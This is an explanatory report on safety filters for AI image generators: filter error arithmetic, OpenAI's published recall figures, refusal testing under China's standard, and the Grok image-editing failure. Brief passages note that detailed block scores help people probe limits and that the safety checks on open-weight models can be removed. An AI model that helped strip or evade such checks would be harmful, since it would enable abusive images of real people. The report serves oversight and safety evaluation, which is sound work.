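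Rewriting is still common. When a developer uses OpenAI's image tool through a chat model, the chat model revises the prompt to improve the result. In an example from OpenAI's guide, the original prompt describes a grey tabby cat hugging an otter "with an orange scarf". The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter, makes both animals cute and adds a heartwarming style, none of which the original specifies. The developer can read the revised prompt, but the user sees it only if the developer displays it. BusinessGhana's *xAI launches an API for generating images* reports that xAI's documentation for an earlier Grok image model also warned that a chat model revised prompts.

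OpenAI has also trained the "thinking" mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0, which reasons about a request before drawing, to turn harmful requests into safe ones. On prompts designed to elicit forbidden pictures, 6.7% of the pictures it generated broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode. Users should therefore see fewer refusals after a long wait.

If the system misjudges a harmless request and draws something tamer, an honest user may not realise that a safety measure caused the change. They may mistake the result for a misunderstanding and keep correcting a description that was already clear. Showing the revised prompt would help, at least where the change was made in the text.

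### Warnings, suspensions and reports

Some responses affect more than the request that triggered them. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced warnings in ChatGPT for people who try to find CSAM. The warning interrupts the attempt, explains the consequences and directs the person to help. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, although specialist support remains available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, and eventually to account closure or a report to the authorities. These measures apply to all of ChatGPT, not just its image generator.

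OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* presents the warnings as a way to interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help. The company consulted child-protection organisations and academics who had evaluated a trial of deterrent messages. An ordinary refusal would stop the request without telling the person where to get help.

A mistaken warning would be much worse for the user than a missing picture. The warning could also reach someone who is trying to disclose abuse, and removing their conversation could discourage them from seeking help. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have jointly commissioned guidance on how AI systems should respond to such disclosures.

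Services also suspend accounts for other kinds of misuse. OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to detect attempts to misuse ChatGPT Images 2.0 for biological harm, and it suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern of such attempts. Riccio and colleagues found Midjourney particularly hard to study because repeatedly sending prompts that it flagged could have gotten them banned from the chat servers they used to access it.

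Penalties based on the number of flags can punish honest users for a check's mistakes. Suppose a service automatically suspended anyone with three flagged requests in a month, and its check wrongly flagged 2% of harmless requests. If the mistakes were independent, someone who made 50 harmless requests in a month would have about an 8% chance of suspension. A lecturer whose harmless anatomical prompts were wrongly flagged 30% of the time would have a 96% chance after 20 requests. The service can avoid most of these suspensions by having a person review flagged requests before it suspends anyone.

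Other people can also learn about a suspension. Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* describes a notice that tells parents when OpenAI has deactivated their child's ChatGPT account. In the example, a longer message names the policy on acts of violence as the one the child violated. A false accusation could be hard for a teenager to disprove, especially if the parents can't see what the system flagged.

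### How much should a service explain?

Services differ in how much they tell people, and often tell developers more than users. When OpenAI's API blocks a request, the error can include the stage (input or output) and a broad category such as "sexual" or "violence", but not the classifier's own labels or scores. OpenAI advises most developers to show users a generic message and keep the details mainly for logs and support. It does allow for "light remediation hints", such as its sample program's suggestion to remove abusive language after a block for harassment.

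Google's Gemini image models return a label such as "IMAGE_SAFETY" for a blocked picture, according to Google Cloud. Imagen can also return rounded safety scores for prompts and for pictures that pass, but not for blocked pictures, whose scores a developer would most want when investigating a false alarm.

The main argument for giving reasons is that honest users can correct their requests or challenge a mistake. Riccio and colleagues found that services sometimes blocked subjects that their published rules didn't clearly prohibit, and called for more transparency. A generic message also makes complaints seem futile. The error message in *API Issue* suggested contacting OpenAI's support, but the developer refused because they expected the company to do nothing. The argument against detailed reasons is that they also inform people who are testing a service's limits.

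The strength of each argument depends on the kind of detail shown. A broad category helps the lecturer with the anatomical illustration, who may not have realised that the check would treat it as sexual. It reveals little to someone who asked for pornography and already knows why the service refused. An exact score such as 0.62 is little use to the lecturer, but it shows someone testing the limits how close the request came to passing. Services could therefore show ordinary users the category at little risk, and OpenAI's advice to keep the message generic seems too cautious for most harms.

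An output block is harder to explain, even when the service names a category, because the user never sees the picture. The word "sexual" makes no sense to someone who asked for an aerobics class, although it may describe the picture accurately. If the service added that the problem was in the picture and not the request, the user would know that the wording might be fine and that another attempt could work.

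## Does checking both ends work better than checking one?

Checking both the prompt and the picture usually stops more harmful requests than checking either one alone. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports that, on a set of prohibited images, the prompt check alone would have caught 77%, the image check alone 87%, and the two together 96%. However, a second check can also wrongly block harmless requests that the first would allow, and it adds little if both checks miss the same harmful requests.

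### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose again that a service receives a million requests, 10,000 of them harmful, and that its input check has 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate. The check misses 1,000 harmful requests and wrongly blocks 19,800 harmless ones.

The service now adds an output check with the same error rates, and the two checks err independently. The output check catches 90% of the 1,000 harmful requests that the input check missed, leaving 100. It also blocks 2% of the 970,200 harmless requests that the input check allowed, bringing the total number of wrong blocks to about 39,200.

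In general, for two independent checks with recalls r₁ and r₂ and false positive rates f₁ and f₂,

share of harmful requests missed = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)

share of harmless requests blocked = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

The two checks' miss rates multiply, so misses fall quickly, while their false positive rates nearly add up. The input check wrongly blocks about 2 harmless requests for every harmful one it stops, but the output check wrongly blocks about 22, because few harmful requests remain by the time it runs. A service might accept the second ratio for sexual pictures of real people but not for mildly bloody paintings.

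The service can also choose how to combine the two verdicts:

| Rule | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input check only | 1,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| Block if either check flags the request | 100 | 39,204 | 20% |
| Block only if both checks flag it | 1,900 | 396 | 95% |

Blocking a request only when both the input and output checks flag it nearly eliminates wrong blocks, but it misses almost twice as many harmful requests as the input check alone. The service also has to generate every picture before it can decide.

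These figures all assume that the two checks make errors independently. If both missed exactly the same harmful requests, 1,000 would still get through, as with one check. Overlap among false alarms is helpful, because if the output check wrongly flagged only pictures whose prompts the input check had already blocked, the number of wrong blocks would stay at 19,800. The lecturer's illustration of breast cancer could trigger false alarms in both checks, since both the prompt and the picture resemble sexual content. The best second check would catch the harmful requests that the first misses and wrongly block only harmless ones that the first also blocks.

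A service could also make its one check stricter instead of adding another. Suppose that at a lower threshold the input check would catch 95% of harmful requests and wrongly block 4% of harmless ones. It would block about as many harmless requests as the independent pair but miss 500 harmful ones instead of 100. The pair would lose this advantage if its two checks missed enough of the same requests. A fair test of two checks against one therefore has to compare them at the same number of wrongly blocked requests, and none of the tests below does so.

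In this example, the input check blocks 28,800 of the million requests, so it saves less than 3% of the computation needed to generate images. Its main benefits are that it catches harmful requests the output check would miss and that users learn about a block sooner.

### Do the checks miss the same things?

Jang and colleagues ran some of the prompts from *CuRSE-Bench*, their collection of culture-specific harms, through five image models. They used the same text filter for all five models, along with each model's built-in image filter. They also tested control prompts, whose harm is obvious without local knowledge. If the two filters are independent, the share of prompts that pass both should equal the product of the shares that pass each. For the controls, the results were:

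| Image model | Pass the text filter | Pass the image filter | Expected to pass both | Actually pass both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 92.1% | 96.4% | 88.8% | 90.0% |
| Stable Diffusion XL 0.9 | 92.1% | 97.1% | 89.4% | 90.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 92.1% | 92.1% | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 92.1% | 91.4% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 92.1% | 95.0% | 87.5% | 89.3% |

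The expected and actual figures are close. For four of the five models, slightly more prompts passed both filters than would be expected if the filters were independent, which suggests that the filters tend to stop the same prompts.

The evidence is thin because the filters blocked so few prompts. The percentages are consistent with a set of 140 control prompts. If that was the set size, the text filter would have blocked 11. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the image filter would also have blocked 11, including four that the text filter blocked, compared with an overlap of about one expected by chance. With Large Turbo, the two filters would have blocked none of the same prompts.

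For Large Turbo, adding the image filter roughly doubled the share of openly harmful control prompts blocked, from 7.9% to 16.4%. That is nearly the full benefit one could expect from a second check, but more than four in five of these prompts still passed.

The problem is even clearer with the culture-specific prompts. The text filter passed 98.9% of them, the image filters passed between 95.0% and 98.9%, and an average of 96.3% passed both. The combined pass rates are within half a percentage point of what independent filters would produce, but independence helps little when neither filter detects the harm. A service would benefit more from a single check that can detect the relevant symbols than from two that can't.

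*T2I-RiskyPrompt* tests stronger filters. Without any filter, 79.0% of its prompts produced at least one risky picture. The best single filter, a keyword list, reduced this to 11.9%. All four filters together, two on the prompt and two on the picture, reduced it only to 8.9%. If the filters had been independent, about 2% of the prompts would have produced a risky picture.

The benefit of combining the filters depended on the subject:

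| Category | No filter | Keyword list | All four filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 97.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Theft and robbery | 72.7% | 5.3% | 0.8% |
| Weapons and conflict | 84.6% | 22.2% | 18.1% |
| Bloody content | 67.6% | 11.6% | 11.2% |
| Political figures | 91.4% | 17.8% | 17.7% |

The image filter Q16 alone stopped 73% of the prompts that would have produced a bloody picture. If it had done equally well on the prompts that the keyword list missed, it would have reduced the share from 11.6% to about 3%. Surprisingly, the other three filters together barely reduced it. This may be because prompts without an obvious word for blood or injury produce milder pictures, which Q16 also tends to pass.

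This test puts the other filters at an unusual disadvantage because the researchers built the keyword list from the test prompts, which left little for the other filters to catch. The combination also includes a second prompt filter, so some of the improvement may not come from checking pictures.

A high combined recall can also be misleading. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) tested a text classifier together with Q16 on pictures whose harm comes from showing two ordinary things together. The pair caught 92.1% of them, although neither filter was designed for such combinations. This result doesn't show that the pair could distinguish these pictures from harmless ones, because the test set contained about ten harmful pictures for every safe one. A filter that flagged everything would have had perfect recall and about 91% precision.

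### OpenAI's measurement of each check

OpenAI published the most direct test of a commercial system in April 2026, for ChatGPT Images 2.0. The company generated images from prompts designed to break its rules, then had an automated grader classify each image ten times and used the consensus. For every image the grader labeled prohibited, OpenAI recorded whether the prompt check and the image check would each have caught it.

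| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Prohibited images | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Expected misses if independent | 20 | 56 |

The last row, calculated from the published figures, shows that the two checks were close to independent. In standard mode, the image check missed 87 prohibited images. The prompt check would have caught 60 of these (69%), leaving 27, and its overall success rate was only a little higher, at 77%. In thinking mode, the prompt check did almost as well on the images that the image check missed as it did overall.

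Checking both the prompt and the image reduced misses by 69% in standard mode and 46% in thinking mode, compared with checking the image alone. This result is much better than the one for the four older filters. A prompt and an image provide different evidence, and a modern check can apparently use both well.

Both checks did worse in thinking mode, but the share of images that were prohibited and missed by both was nearly the same, at about 0.9% in standard mode and 0.8% in thinking mode. Thinking mode is trained to turn harmful requests into safe pictures, so it produced far fewer prohibited images for the checks to catch. Those that remained may have been harder to recognise. A safer image model can therefore make the same check look worse by lowering its recall.

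The table doesn't count prohibited images that the grader failed to recognise as misses, because they aren't among the 685 or the 464. If the grader and the checks miss the same kinds of images, such as those containing symbols from a particular culture, the true recall is lower. OpenAI also didn't report how many acceptable images the checks would have blocked. The second check caught more prohibited images, but the figures don't show whether one stricter check could have done as well with the same number of wrong blocks.

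### The checks in ChatGPT Images 2.5

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September 2026 with checks at four points:

1. **The request.** Language models compare the request with OpenAI's policy before it reaches the image generator. Images 2.0 used classifiers at this point.
2. **Uploaded pictures.** Image classifiers look for uploads that may break the rules.
3. **The upload and the prompt together.** A combined analysis looks for malicious edits, such as a harmful change to an ordinary photograph. The description of Images 2.0 doesn't include this step.
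4. **The finished picture.** The system checks the result before the user sees it.

A single safety reasoning model monitors the inputs and the finished picture, which makes it easier to apply the same policy to both. But if the model misinterprets a rule, it may make the same mistake in both checks, which reduces the value of the second.

The table below gives the results by category for Sunburst, one of the product's two image models, in the OpenAI test with difficult prompts mentioned earlier. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the prohibited images that got through as a share of all cases that did not end in a safe image.

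| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Prohibited image shown | Shown as a share of blocked or shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 0.6% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 2.9% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 3.8% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0.0% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 4.8% |
| Political content | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 3.7% |
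| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 6.2% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 21.9% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 6.4% |
| **Overall** | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 4.7% |

The shares of prohibited images shown were similarly low for sexual content and violence. For sexual content, this was mostly due to the checks, which blocked almost nine in ten prompts. The system blocked only one in six violent prompts, but most of the violent prompts led to images that OpenAI's policy allows. The low share for violence therefore depends heavily on what the image model drew. The model may have toned down the violence, or the policy may permit more of it.

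The system performs worst on wrongdoing. Only 2.86% of the prompts led to a prohibited image, but that is about one for every four prompts the system blocked. These images may be hard to recognise because they often look ordinary, as a forged record does. The last column may understate the checks' true miss rate, because some blocked prompts might have produced safe images.

Some of these percentages come from very few images. They are consistent with a test in which 1 of 193 sexual prompts and 7 of 245 prompts about wrongdoing led to a prohibited image. The perfect score for extremism is consistent with a test of only 39 prompts.

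The improvement over Images 2.0 is also uncertain. In the same test, the older product showed prohibited images for 1.64% of prompts, but the difference from the newer product's 1.09% was not statistically significant. In OpenAI's April test, the older product had a rate of about 0.9%, perhaps because the prompts or the grading differed. Any of these rates could be different in another test.

The September results are less informative than the April ones about the value of checking both ends, because OpenAI combined input and output blocks in one column. Readers can't tell which check stopped the sexual prompts or how many pictures the service generated and then discarded. OpenAI again gave no false positive rate.

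Outside testers obtain prohibited images despite such checks, and Giakoumoglou and colleagues concluded that automated moderation lets a substantial amount of harmful content through.

### What other companies disclose

Few companies publish enough data to calculate how much a second check adds. Google Cloud's documentation lists the categories that Google checks in the prompt and in the picture. This helps developers find gaps in coverage, but it doesn't show how well the checks work in any category.

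Stability AI says in its transparency report for April 2024 to April 2025 that its API filters both inputs and outputs. The company also compares uploaded pictures with a database of known CSAM, notifies users in writing when it takes action against them, and lets them appeal. It sent 13 reports to NCMEC, but the transparency report gives no recall or false positive rate for the filters.

Stability AI may already collect some of the necessary data. Its moderators review flagged prompts and pictures, as well as some that the filters passed. If the company chose the passed items at random, it could estimate how many harmful requests its filters miss. It would need a large sample, because if one passed request in 1,000 were harmful, reviewers would have to examine 10,000 to find about ten. Reviewing the flagged items would also show how many blocks were wrong.

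Runway also describes several layers of detection without publishing error rates. It manually reviews all content flagged in its child-safety checks and sent 516 reports to NCMEC in 2025, about 40 times as many as Stability AI. The difference doesn't show that Runway's checks are better, since the counts cover different periods. A company may also send more reports because it has more users, more of them attempt abuse, or it detects a larger share of the attempts.

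OpenAI's April figures are a useful example for other companies. They give the recall of each check alone and of both together, so anyone can calculate the overlap. If a company also reported the share of harmless requests flagged by each check alone and by both together, customers could see how many more harmful requests the second check catches and how many more harmless ones it wrongly flags.

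### China's tests for both kinds of error

China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, requires tests for both missed and wrongful refusals. The standard, titled *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect in November 2025 and covers images as well as text. Services must refuse requests that are obviously extreme or obviously intended to produce illegal or "unhealthy" content, and must answer all others.

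To test this, a service needs one set of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should not. The second set must cover subjects on which a cautious system might refuse too often, including China's political system, history and ethnic groups, as well as gender and health. The service must update both sets at least once a month.

Using both sets makes it harder for a service to pass by refusing everything or refusing nothing, because the first set contains questions it should refuse and the second contains questions it should answer. Tech Jack Solutions, a website that summarises the standard's thresholds, reports that assessors test 300 questions from the first set and that the service must correctly refuse at least 95% of them. The standard's general rule for the second set is that the service should answer every question.

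The standard also requires at least 90% of sampled model-generated content to be free of 31 listed risks. It defines model-generated content as the model's direct output before any further processing, so a service can't meet this requirement just by adding a good output check.

The standard also requires services to check user input with keywords, classifiers or other means. Its guidance on testing calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. Lists this long also block some harmless prompts, so the second set of questions is especially useful.

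Whether a refusal is wrongful under this standard depends on Chinese policy. The listed risks include inciting the subversion of state power and harming the national image, so a refusal that is correct in China could be an error under another country's rules. A regulator elsewhere could still use the same method to test for both errors under a different policy.

### Checks that users can remove

Checking both ends helps only if the checks run. A company that hosts an image model runs them on its own computers, where users can't switch them off. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine. The input and output checks are usually separate programs that the image model can work without, so whoever controls the computer decides whether to use them.

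People often have legitimate reasons to remove the checks. Jang and colleagues switched off the safety checker during generation in one test so that they could apply it separately to the finished pictures. An artist might remove the checker because it keeps blocking harmless nudes. But someone who wants prohibited pictures can remove it too. In the earlier example, removing both checks would let 10,000 harmful requests through instead of 100.

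Stability AI offers models through an API and also releases some openly. It can check every request to its API, but for the open models it has to rely mainly on work done before release. It filters the training data, tests the model for harmful abilities, and uses further training to remove those it finds. Before Stable Diffusion 3 was released, a British police unit helped test whether it could produce CSAM, and the testers were unable to generate any.

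Changes to the model itself are harder to remove than a separate check because they are part of the file that people download, but they are not permanent. Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested some models that members of the public had trained further and that bypass the original content restrictions.

Even the label marking a picture as AI-generated can depend on how someone runs the model. Stability AI attaches signed information about a picture's origin when a developer uses its API, but has not built this into its open models. A website that relied on these labels would identify pictures made through the API but miss those that people made by running the open models themselves.

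### The Grok image-editing failure

Grok's developer ran the service itself and could have checked every input and output, but the chatbot still produced abusive images on a large scale. In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X could upload a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to alter it with a few words. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports that users had Grok edit images of children to undress them and put them in sexualised positions. Users generated and shared at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse on the platform. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes similar images of women, celebrities and politicians, made from ordinary photographs posted online.

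This failure had more to do with how checks were deployed than with the limits of detection technology. The uploaded photographs were ordinary, so a check on them alone would probably have found nothing wrong. But the instructions were simple, and the results were sexualised pictures of recognisable people. Sexual content is one of the harms that existing checks detect best, and a check that compared the photograph with the instruction could also have identified many of the requests. Public accounts don't establish which checks were running, so they may have been missing, too lenient or badly designed for edits.

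The company restricted these edits in January 2026, after the pictures had spread. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) links a British inquiry to the reports of sexualised deepfakes, and Ofcom (2026), the regulator responsible, published an update on its Grok investigation in October. The European Commission is also investigating, and an EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect at the start of December.

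Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules or better enforcement of the rules it has. The EU's Digital Services Act already contains a framework for dealing with systemic risks from large platforms, and Vergnolle argues it should have helped prevent the scandal.
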